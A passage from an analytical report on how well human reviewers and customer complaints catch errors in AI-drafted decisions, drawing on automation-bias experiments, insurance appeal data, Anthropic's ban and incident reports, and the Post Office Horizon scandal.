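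Whether hiding the verdict improves results is less certain. Centres that hid it recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration, 3.96% against 4.16%, and found about as many cancers. But their first readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, also recalled fewer women, so the centres must have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in a programme without arbitration, where readers found 83% of cancers when the first verdict was hidden and 76% when it was visible, but more healthy women had biopsies when it was hidden. Hiding a colleague's verdict usually costs little, so a department that already pays for two readings has good reason to do it.

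### Why two readers of the same draft are not independent

The reviewer of an AI-drafted decision can see the AI's verdict, and so can a second reviewer. Even if the two reviewers never see each other's decisions, both have read the same draft and perhaps the same summary, so they tend to miss the same errors.

A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so together they catch 64%. Now suppose both rely on an AI summary that hides half of the errors, and each independently catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 40% overall, but together they catch 96% of the visible half, or 48% of all errors. The second reviewer then adds eight percentage points instead of 24.

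A flight-simulation experiment at the University of Illinois at Chicago suggests that people with an automated aid can miss events they would have noticed without it. The experiment is one of five studies that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In it, 80 students kept a symbol on target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an aid that told them when to respond, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while those without it missed 0.2. Most of the misses came from relying on the aid, although students who had it did slightly better over all 100 events.

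In another of the studies, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, individuals and pairs taken together missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

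If partners' misses had been independent, the pairs should have done much better. Someone who misses 31% of events alone, roughly the average here, would miss only about 10% with an equally good, independent partner. A comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals would probably have detected a difference that large.

The result was disappointing partly because both partners had other work besides checking. The "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped to watch the screen and also worked through 75 multiplication problems. Someone whose only task is to check drafts might contribute more. But people can also put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A first reviewer who knows a colleague will check the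 draft may read it less carefully, and the colleague may assume the first reading was thorough.

The crew study also tested cheaper measures. Neither telling students that they must verify each instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it had a significant effect. Students who were taught how people over-rely on automated aids, and how to avoid it, followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those with ordinary training. This training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. For a claims team, an hour of such training would cost far less than a second reader, but it might do little for errors that nothing in the draft points to.

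A more independent second reader would decide the case from the file without seeing the AI's draft. Software could then compare the two decisions and send disagreements to a third person, as English screening centres do. The software should record the reader's decision before she sees the draft, because the physicians in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct answers once they learned that the AI disagreed. This reader would not rely on the concealing summary in the example above, but her review would not help with a letter that Laura never sent or a wrong rule that both she and the AI follow.

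### Alternating between doing and checking

Few departments can afford to have someone redo every case, but reviewers could do some by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly doing a task by hand makes people better at supervising the machine that normally does it.

Participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves, while an automated system monitored the engines. The system sometimes failed, and participants had to notice when it did. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many failures took it over. A control group had the task automated throughout.

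Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took over the engines for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward, even though the system was again doing the task. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would last for a day or a week.

It is also unclear why the manual work helped. It may have reminded participants what a failing engine looks like, or drawn their attention back to a display they had neglected while steering. Only the first explanation applies fully to a reviewer who reads one draft at a time. A reviewer who has just worked out a food-spoilage claim by hand from the policy, the address and the weather records knows which details decide it, and may be quicker to look for them in the next draft.

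For a claims department, alternation has an advantage over ordinary rotation because reviewers can keep their specialty. It also provides independent readings of a case, which a second look at the AI's draft can't. If the AI drafts a decision on each hand-worked case and the software hides it from the reviewer, the department can compare the two decisions afterwards. Each disagreement points to a mistake by the reviewer or the AI, and a colleague can find out which.

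The main drawback is the time it takes. If reviewers at the illustrative firm with 10,000 drafts a day decided 2% of the cases from scratch, at 15 minutes each, they would spend 50 hours a day on them. Reviewing all 10,000 drafts at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, so the manual cases would increase the department's workload by more than half. The firm could reduce the added time by following the second group's arrangement in the 1996 experiment and giving manual cases only to reviewers who have recently missed planted errors. Both arrangements improved detection in the simulator, so reviewers who already catch most errors may not need the practice.

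## How many wrong decisions do customers flag?

Some wrong drafts will get past reviewers however an organisation arranges them, and it then depends on customers to object. It is hard to know how often they do, because nobody counts the errors that customers accept. The best evidence comes from American health insurance, where a government watchdog checked a random sample of denials. Its results, compared with the number of successful appeals, suggest that appeals corrected at most about half of the wrong denials. Those patients often had a doctor who could appeal for them, so the share is probably lower for refunds and small claims.

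### Four steps to a flag

Laura, the insurance customer whose food spoiled, could flag her denial because she received it, knew that a storm had hit her street, knew how to complain and thought $250 was worth the trouble. If any of these conditions fails, a wrong decision goes unflagged. The share that customers flag is therefore a product:

share flagged = *l* × *t* × *c* × *e*

Here *l* is the share of affected people who learn of the decision, *t* is the share of them who can tell it is wrong, *c* is the share of them who then find the channel, and *e* is the share of them who then think flagging is worth the effort.

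Suppose, for illustration, that the four shares are 90%, 50%, 60% and 30%. Then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08

and customers flag eight wrong decisions in 100. If the organisation made sure that everyone learned of the decision, the figure would rise only to nine. If it made complaining so easy that 60% bothered instead of 30%, the figure would double to 16. It pays to find the weakest step before spending money on any of them.

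Real systems fail at different steps. Many of the people whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused of fraud learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal. In American health insurance, many customers don't know whether they can appeal outside their insurer. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 survey in which only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and another 51% were unsure. Of the insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal. That figure is not an estimate of the share of wrong decisions that customers flag, because not all of those problems involved a wrong decision and a phone call may have settled some of them.

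### Two court orders that lawyers checked

Flags work well when the affected person can pass all four steps, as lawyers in two American court cases did in July 2025.

On 30 June of that year, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, CorMedix's lawyer wrote to the court on 22 July, listing three cited cases whose outcomes the opinion had stated backwards, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and statements it had wrongly attributed to the company. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules, and that the published opinion was an early draft that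 had skipped the usual review.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, had a similar problem with an order of 20 July that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it, and Wingate (2025) acknowledged that this draft also went out without the normal review. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the state's lawyers found that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. Wingate replaced the order within three days.

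The lawyers received the orders automatically. They could look up every cited case, they knew how to file a motion or write to the judge, and their clients had a lot at stake. Someone who gets a letter refusing a $40 refund usually has only the letter. The errors were also easy to prove, because the quotations could be checked against the decisions. Two successes are weak evidence of how many faulty orders have gone unnoticed.

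In both cases the flag came from the side that had lost. Lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had cited Neals's opinion to support their clients, and they did not offer to withdraw the citation until opposing lawyers pointed out errors in the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published part of the CorMedix letter, which mentions that the problems had already come up in that other lawsuit. The first people to examine the opinion closely may therefore have been the opposing lawyers in that lawsuit, who had a reason to hope it was wrong.

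### Errors that nobody has a reason to flag

A customer who gets a $400 refund on a $40 order is unlikely to complain. She may not notice, and if she does, flagging the error can only cost her money. The same goes for a policyholder whose insurer pays a claim it should have refused.

Omissions go unreported for a different reason, which is that customers can't spot them without knowing what the reply should have contained. If an AI-drafted reply leaves out a warning that two medicines interact, it still looks helpful to a patient who doesn't know about the interaction.

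Other errors harm people who never receive the decision. Suppose an AI drafts a decision that wrongly clears a seller's account after a fraud check, and a person approves it. Buyers the seller later cheats can report the seller, but they cannot flag the decision because they don't know about it.

These gaps limit how many errors a flag queue can catch. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 wrong decisions, 40 favour the customer, 20 omit something, ten harm a third party and 30 visibly go against the customer. If customers flag a fifth of the last group and none of the others, the queue catches six of the 100. The queue also gives a skewed picture of the AI's errors, because nearly all the wrong decisions in it are too harsh on the customer. A manager who judges the AI by the number of flags could reduce that number by making the AI overpay customers.

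### Account bans at Anthropic

Account bans should be among the easier decisions to flag. A banned user finds out the next time she tries to use the service, and she knows what she used it for. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many users appeal. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's systems for detecting violations and enforcing its rules run on classifiers, which are specially prompted or trained versions of Claude.

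Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and the company overturned 42,000, compared with 1,700 in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The table starts with the second half of 2024, when Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts; in the first half of 2025 it banned fewer, but a larger share of users appealed (Anthropic, 2025).

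| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans grew 25-fold. The classifiers may have become less accurate, or the staff who handle appeals may have become more willing to give users the benefit of the doubt. The mix of bans may also have changed, since Anthropic bans people for opening accounts from unsupported countries as well as for misuse. The totals are not detailed enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

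The 10.6% overturn rate covers only the 3.5% of banned users who appealed, so it isn't the share of all bans that were wrong. Users who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Someone who runs hundreds of spam accounts may open new ones instead of appealing, while a student who lost an account with a year of her work in it has a strong reason to appeal. Anthropic made 42,000 wrong bans if no unappealed ban was wrong, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones.

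The gap between these two figures depends on how much more likely a wrongly banned user is to appeal than a rightly banned one. Call that ratio *k*. Of the 398,000 appeals, 42,000 succeeded and 356,000 did not. Assuming that staff decided every appeal correctly, the total number of wrong bans, in thousands, is

*W* = 42 × 11,400 ÷ (356*k* + 42)

| Wrongly banned users are ... as likely to appeal | Wrong bans in total | Share of wrong bans appealed |
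|---|---|---|
| equally | 1.2 million | 3.5% |
| twice | 635,000 | 7% |
| 5 times | 263,000 | 16% |
| 10 times | 133,000 | 32% |
| 32 times | 42,000 | 100% |

A ratio of five or ten seems more believable than either extreme, but that is a guess. Even at ten, two thirds of the wrongly banned users would never have appealed. The total could also exceed 1.2 million if spammers appeal routinely and innocent users mostly give up. The assumption about appeals is also generous, because if staff wrongly turned down some of the 356,000, the number of wrong bans is higher in every row.

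Anthropic could narrow the range by having people recheck a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. It publishes no such check alongside its totals, and no breakdown of bans or appeals by reason. It also doesn't report how long appeals took or how many bans a person looked at before they took effect.

Difficulty finding the appeal form probably doesn't explain the low appeal rate. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in as usual and fill in a form they reach from there. Some users have presumably lost interest in the account or know they broke the rules. Others may doubt that an appeal will achieve anything, especially as the page gives no deadline and warns of slower replies than normal.

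### Appeals against health insurers

American health insurers publish more about denials and appeals than most organisations do, though not all of these denials involve AI. KFF's figures for HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where people buy their own insurance, cover claims for care that the patient has already received. Its figures for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people, cover requests for prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve care beforehand. The Medicare Advantage figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

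| Decision | Number | Appealed | Share of appeals overturned | Overturned, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bans, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| HealthCare.gov in-network denials, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation denials, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

Medicare Advantage patients have more reason to appeal because they are still waiting for the treatment, and their doctors can appeal for them. Many HealthCare.gov denials, by contrast, may not be worth contesting. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and a clinic can often fix these problems by sending a new claim. The 0.3% therefore does not mean that the other 99.7% of patients went without something they were owed.

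Overturn rates depend as much on how insurers handle appeals as on how often they are wrong. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials and Centene 95.5%. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% on HealthCare.gov. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the doctor left out a document the first time. Medicare Advantage insurers may also overturn denials more readily because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

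That rule removes the last two steps from the second round of appeal, because patients don't have to find the outside reviewer or decide whether appealing again is worth the effort. On HealthCare.gov, patients have to request outside review, and they did so for only about 4% of upheld denials, although not every denial qualified.

To learn how many denials were wrong, someone has to examine the ones nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. It took a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The Texas Medical Association's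 *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts this at about 1,631 requests in that week, or nearly 85,000 a year.

In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials, according to KFF. Treating that share as the error rate would overstate the true rate about sixfold.

The two sources together give a rough catch rate for appeals. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and if insurers reversed just over 80% of those, they reversed about six of every 100 denials. The inspector general found that 13 of every 100 denials were wrong, so if each reversal corrected one of these errors, appeals caught 6 ÷ 13, or 46%, of them. But some reversals were only partial, and others probably resulted from new documents rather than a mistake in the first decision. The Advisory Board (2022), a health care research firm, reports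 that insurers reversed only about 3% of the prior authorisation denials in the inspector general's study, so appeals would have caught no more than about a quarter of the errors.

Some of the errors would have been hard for a patient to recognise. Insurers had refused scans because the patient had not had an X-ray first, though Medicare's rules do not require one. A patient who reads that she needs an X-ray has little reason to suspect that the insurer added the requirement.

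A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, shows how easily the two rates get mixed up. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that the company denies care using nH Predict, an AI model with "a 90% error rate". They later explain that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from KFF's research on the HealthCare.gov market, not Medicare Advantage. Even if both numbers were right, appeals would have shown 0.18% of denials (0.2% × 90%) to be wrong and left 99.8% of denials unexamined.

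The plaintiffs also allege obstacles to flagging a decision. They say that UnitedHealth's staff refuse to show patients the model's reports, calling them proprietary, and that after a patient wins an appeal, the company requests new records to restart the process. If so, patients can't see why they were refused and gain less by winning an appeal. UnitedHealth calls the suit unfounded and says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The case was still in court in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

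### Unreported side effects

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary flags for decades. Doctors, and in many countries patients, can report suspected side effects, and researchers have compared these reports with the side effects found by monitoring patients closely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites an analysis by Hazell and colleagues that found under-reporting as high as 94%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* calls the extent of under-reporting unknown but cites a 2006 estimate that people report 5% to 10% of side effects.

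Even the most serious cases can go unreported. Of 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. But reporting rates can be much higher, as at an Australian hospital that filed reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

An appeal may get a customer her money or account back, whereas reporting a side effect doesn't help the doctor's current patient, so the drug figures probably overstate how often customers stay silent about a loss. They are a better guide when flagging wouldn't help the customer, such as when she gets a misleading answer and then finds the right one elsewhere.

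The reasons patients give for not reporting match the steps above. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. Ten of them mentioned ignorance, which included not recognising a side effect and not knowing that patients could report one. Between 11% and 73% of respondents gave such reasons, while 4% to 17% blamed the time or trouble involved. Effort may be a bigger obstacle than these figures suggest, because people who have never heard of the form have not yet had to decide whether to fill it in. As more people learn about the form, more of them will face that obstacle.

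Others told someone who could not or did not pass the complaint on. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* (Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian survey in which 77.5% of patients said they would contact their doctor about a side effect, but 82.9% did not know they could report it themselves. Customers may likewise explain an error to a call-centre agent and assume they have flagged it, but nobody who could correct the decision will hear of it unless the agent enters it in the queue.

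### Who flags, and who gets heard

Education was the most consistent predictor of who reports side effects in the studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed. All three studies that found a link with education found that better-educated people were more likely to report. One study each found that people with higher incomes, people of higher social grade and people in cities reported more or were more willing to report. Results for age conflicted.

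Evidence about appeals is less direct because insurers publish totals without the income or education of the people who appealed. But KFF's survey found that 58% of people with Medicare knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer, compared with 45% of those on Medicaid and 34% of those with marketplace plans.

Unequal flagging can mislead an organisation about whom its AI treats badly. In a hypothetical case, an insurer's AI wrongly denies 1,000 claims from graduates and 1,000 from people who left school early. If 10% of the graduates complain but only 4% of the early school leavers do, the insurer sees 100 errors against graduates and 40 against early school leavers. It might conclude that the AI is harsher on graduates and focus on their claims.

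Public attention also helps customers get a wrong decision acknowledged. On 28 November 2026, a developer posted that Google had suspended his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, one of its AI products. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Elon Musk and the head of Epic Games joined the discussion. Google soon called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed its anti-hijacking systems, and promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. That last change could help users whose complaints get no publicity. But most people who lose an account cannot count on a post going viral, and losing a Google account can also mean losing the email address they would complain from.

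Public complaints can also reveal disputes that an appeal form does not capture. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes users who wrote on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. The posts do not prove that the bans were wrong, since the company does not offer Claude everywhere. Staff would still have to check these cases as they would an appeal.

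### The cost of unfounded flags

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 356,000 appeals that it did not uphold, more than eight for each ban it overturned. Some of these users probably had a good case that staff failed to recognise, and others sincerely believed they had followed the rules, but the company had to handle every appeal. If each appeal takes ten minutes (an illustrative figure), all 398,000 would take about 66,000 hours, or the working time of about 66 people for half a year. That is just over an hour and a half for each restored account. At the late 2025 success rate of about one in 30, it would have been five hours.

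Staff who handle appeals may also miss errors because most appeals fail, just as reviewers may miss them when they rarely see a wrong draft. A handler who has rejected 29 appeals in a row may not read the thirtieth very carefully.

Making it harder to appeal reduces the workload but shuts out some people with a good case. Anthropic accepts appeals only from users who log in to the banned account. This stops strangers from appealing in someone else's name, but it also stops owners who can no longer log in. Suppose the company introduced a longer form that deterred half of the unfounded appeals and a fifth of the justified ones. At ten minutes per appeal, the form would save about 31,000 hours but leave 8,400 wrongly banned users without their accounts. A better filter would ask for something an honest user can easily supply, such as a description of what she used the account for, which staff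 could compare with the account's activity.

AI is likely to increase the number of flags, since KFF expects it could help patients and their doctors appeal denials. Patients who struggle with official letters could gain the most, which might narrow the gap between educated and less educated customers. But the same tools make unfounded appeals easier to write. The German researchers note that growth in the European database of side effects seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions. Such reports can still be useful, but a flag queue that doubles in length may not contain twice as many serious errors.

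Malicious flags can do more damage than unfounded appeals. An unfounded appeal mostly wastes time, or at worst restores an account that deserved its ban, but a malicious flag can cause a new wrong decision against an innocent person. For example, a seller might flag a rival's account as fraudulent and ask friends to do the same, hoping that an AI will draft a ban and a hurried reviewer will approve it. A reviewer can guard against this by looking for evidence in the account itself, such as undelivered orders, and giving little weight to the number of people who complained.

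## Can a flag queue reveal a fault that affects many customers?

A flag queue can help an organisation correct the decision about the customer who complained. It can also reveal a systematic fault, a single cause that makes the AI wrong in the same way in many cases. An organisation can correct individual decisions well for years without ever using the queue to find systematic faults.

Like reviewers, complaint handlers can correct individual cases of a recurring error without revealing that it recurs. Suppose the weather agent keeps confusing Laura's district with another. One handler pays Laura's claim and closes the file, and a week later a different handler does the same for her neighbour. Neither handler has reason to suspect a pattern, and the customers have no reason to keep complaining once they are paid, so resolving each case well can delay the discovery of the fault.

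Finding the cause matters more than correcting any single decision, because most people with a wrong decision never flag it. If customers flag eight of every 100 wrong decisions, as in the earlier illustration, handling flags one by one corrects eight at most. Once the insurer knows the cause, it can search its records for every claim that the agent matched to the wrong district and pay the other 92 customers too.

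### Horizon: corrections without a diagnosis

The British Post Office has used Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches since about 1999. Horizon is ordinary software, not AI, but the postmasters who ran the branches were in much the same position as Laura. Horizon produced a figure, the Post Office held them liable for it, and they had to persuade someone that it was wrong. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), concludes that bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that did not exist. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. The Post Office resisted their complaints for years, and courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence.

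Staff corrected many individual errors. In October 2015, a postmaster in Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 to a part-time branch. The screen stayed open, the postmaster pressed Enter three more times, and Horizon recorded a transfer of £32,000. Fujitsu then searched for other cash pouches that Horizon had recorded twice and found 112 cases since 2010. Fraser (2019), the judge in the postmasters' lawsuit, notes in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that the Post Office or the postmasters had corrected 108 of them at the time, yet neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu knew of the bug until late 2015. Its effects looked exactly like those of a postmaster entering the same pouch twice by mistake.

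The 112 cases probably come from more than one bug. A later Fujitsu report, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), links only 47 of them to the Dalmellington fault. The other 65 equal the report's combined total for two earlier bugs, which Fujitsu fixed in April 2010 and January 2011. The Dalmellington fault still went unrecognised for about five years, while people corrected at least 43 of its 47 errors. Searching for repeated barcodes exposed it, but counting corrections would not have, because the Post Office used its process for correcting cash transfers about 20,000 times a year.

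In another case, old figures from 2010 reappeared in the accounts of 14 branches a year later. The two branches with the largest errors told the Post Office, which wrote off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate, according to a Fujitsu note that Fraser quotes. The errors returned the following year. This time one branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and engineers there had found the cause by 28 February. They could probably have found it a year earlier if the Post Office had passed on the first reports.

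A witness told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that the helpdesk should log each incident so that the volume could be measured. These counts help only if someone investigates what they mean. Amandeep Singh, who worked on the helpdesk in 2000 and 2001, testified that staff saw callers as incompetent or corrupt, and that some singled out Asian postmasters. According to Computer Weekly's *IT worker evidence reveals a toxic Post Office IT helpdesk*, Singh said staff preferred to blame the caller rather than ask "why we are having so many calls about this".

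Many postmasters complained that the helpdesk made them feel they were the only ones with a problem. Jacqueline McDonald made 256 calls about transactions and balancing before a 2008 audit led to her suspension. She later pleaded guilty to theft and false accounting and received an 18-month prison sentence. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry retells such cases as the postmasters described them and makes no findings about their details. Even so, 256 calls from one branch should have led someone to examine its computer system.

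Some disputes also looked like agreement in the records. From 2005, a postmaster who wanted to contest a correction of more than £150 had to select "accept and settle centrally" and then raise the dispute separately. In its closing submissions to the inquiry, Post Office Limited concedes that it effectively treated anyone who took only the first step as having accepted the debt. It has since added an on-screen way to register a dispute. An insurer would make the same mistake if it assumed that every customer who cashed a partial payment was satisfied.

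Better records alone would not have prevented the scandal. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce false data, while the organisation maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry has yet to set out the full evidence for this. Its chair wrote in July that the five remaining volumes were still some months from publication (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

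### Two incidents at Anthropic

Even a company that wants to find a fault can take weeks to do it. Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025 (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*), and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, got worse in March and April 2026 (Anthropic, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Anthropic traced each decline to three separate causes.

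| What went wrong | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious coding errors appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5 model), 12 September (Opus 3 model) | 9 to 18 |
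| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| An instruction to keep answers short reduced coding quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The 30-day figure for the first fault covers the time until Anthropic began deploying the fix. The fix took until 16 September to reach all of the company's own platforms, and customers who used Claude through Amazon waited longer.

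Users began complaining in early August 2025, when the first fault affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Anthropic found these reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints spiked. Two days later, in the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers did not immediately connect the spike with the change, because they had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

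Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. User feedback therefore gave the engineers specific examples to examine, in addition to a count of complaints. After Anthropic fixed the third fault in one model, user reports led it to the same problem in another.

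The bug of 26 March 2026 is the best evidence that user flags can catch what reviewers miss. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by clearing Claude's old reasoning once, but the software cleared it at every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had chosen its approach. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

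Engineers learned from the complaints that something was wrong, but they needed experiments to find the cause. They traced part of the decline to the instruction about short answers by removing lines from Claude Code's instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Users felt that Anthropic was slow to believe them. Fortune reported that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Anthropic disputed that it had lacked transparency. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 session files, which showed Claude doing less research before it edited code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, her findings closely matched the causes that Anthropic later named,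 though Anthropic did not confirm all of her findings.

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on live systems and build better tools for investigating feedback. After the 2026 incident, it promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every change to the tool's instructions more broadly, and release risky changes gradually. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers, whether or not they had complained. The 2026 incident is weak evidence about whether the 2025 measures worked, because the new faults were in the Claude Code product and not in the servers.

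A claims department would probably find such faults harder to spot. Many programmers use Claude Code every day and can compare this week's answers with last week's, but a customer who makes one claim a year can't tell that the AI has got worse. She also couldn't do what Laurenzo did, because she has only her own file.

### How long a fault can hide in the daily count

Early reports of a fault are easy to dismiss because normal daily variation in flags can hide them. Suppose an organisation averages 100 flags a day and a new fault adds ten. If flags arrive independently, the daily total follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, or 10 in this case. A day with 110 flags is therefore only one standard deviation above the average and looks ordinary.

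The excess becomes clearer as days add up. After *n* days the fault has added 10*n* flags, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to √(100*n*), or 10√*n*. The excess, measured in standard deviations, is

10*n* ÷ 10√*n* = √*n*

The expected excess reaches three standard deviations, a common alarm threshold, after nine days. Even that is optimistic, because the actual total by then is about as likely to be below the threshold as above it, and the calculation assumes that the manager starts counting on the day the fault begins. If she looks at each day separately and investigates only when there are more than 130 flags, she has about a 3% chance of noticing the fault on any given day.

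Suppose staff sort the flags by cause, and the affected category normally gets four a day, with a standard deviation of 2. Ten extra flags would then put the first day's count five standard deviations above normal.

| | All flags together | The affected category |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flags per day | 100 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 2 |
| Extra flags per day | 10 | 10 |
| Days to reach three standard deviations | 9 | 1 |
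| Days if the standard deviation is twice as large | 36 | 2 |

If customers flag eight in 100 wrong decisions, ten extra flags a day mean 125 extra wrong decisions a day. The organisation that sorts its flags notices the fault after about 125 extra wrong decisions, and the one that watches only the total notices it after about 1,125.

The last row of the table matters because real flags are not fully independent. One angry customer may send five, and a news story may prompt hundreds of people to complain on the same day. A manager can allow for some patterns because they are predictable. Calls to the Horizon helpdesk peaked on Wednesdays, when postmasters balanced their books, so comparing each Wednesday with earlier Wednesdays would have made sense.

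Sorting flags into categories also creates false alarms. A category that averages four flags a day will get 11 or more by chance on about one day in 350. With 25 such categories, staff would get a false alarm roughly every two weeks, which is acceptable if checking one takes an hour. With 1,000 categories, they would get nearly three a day and would soon start to ignore alarms.

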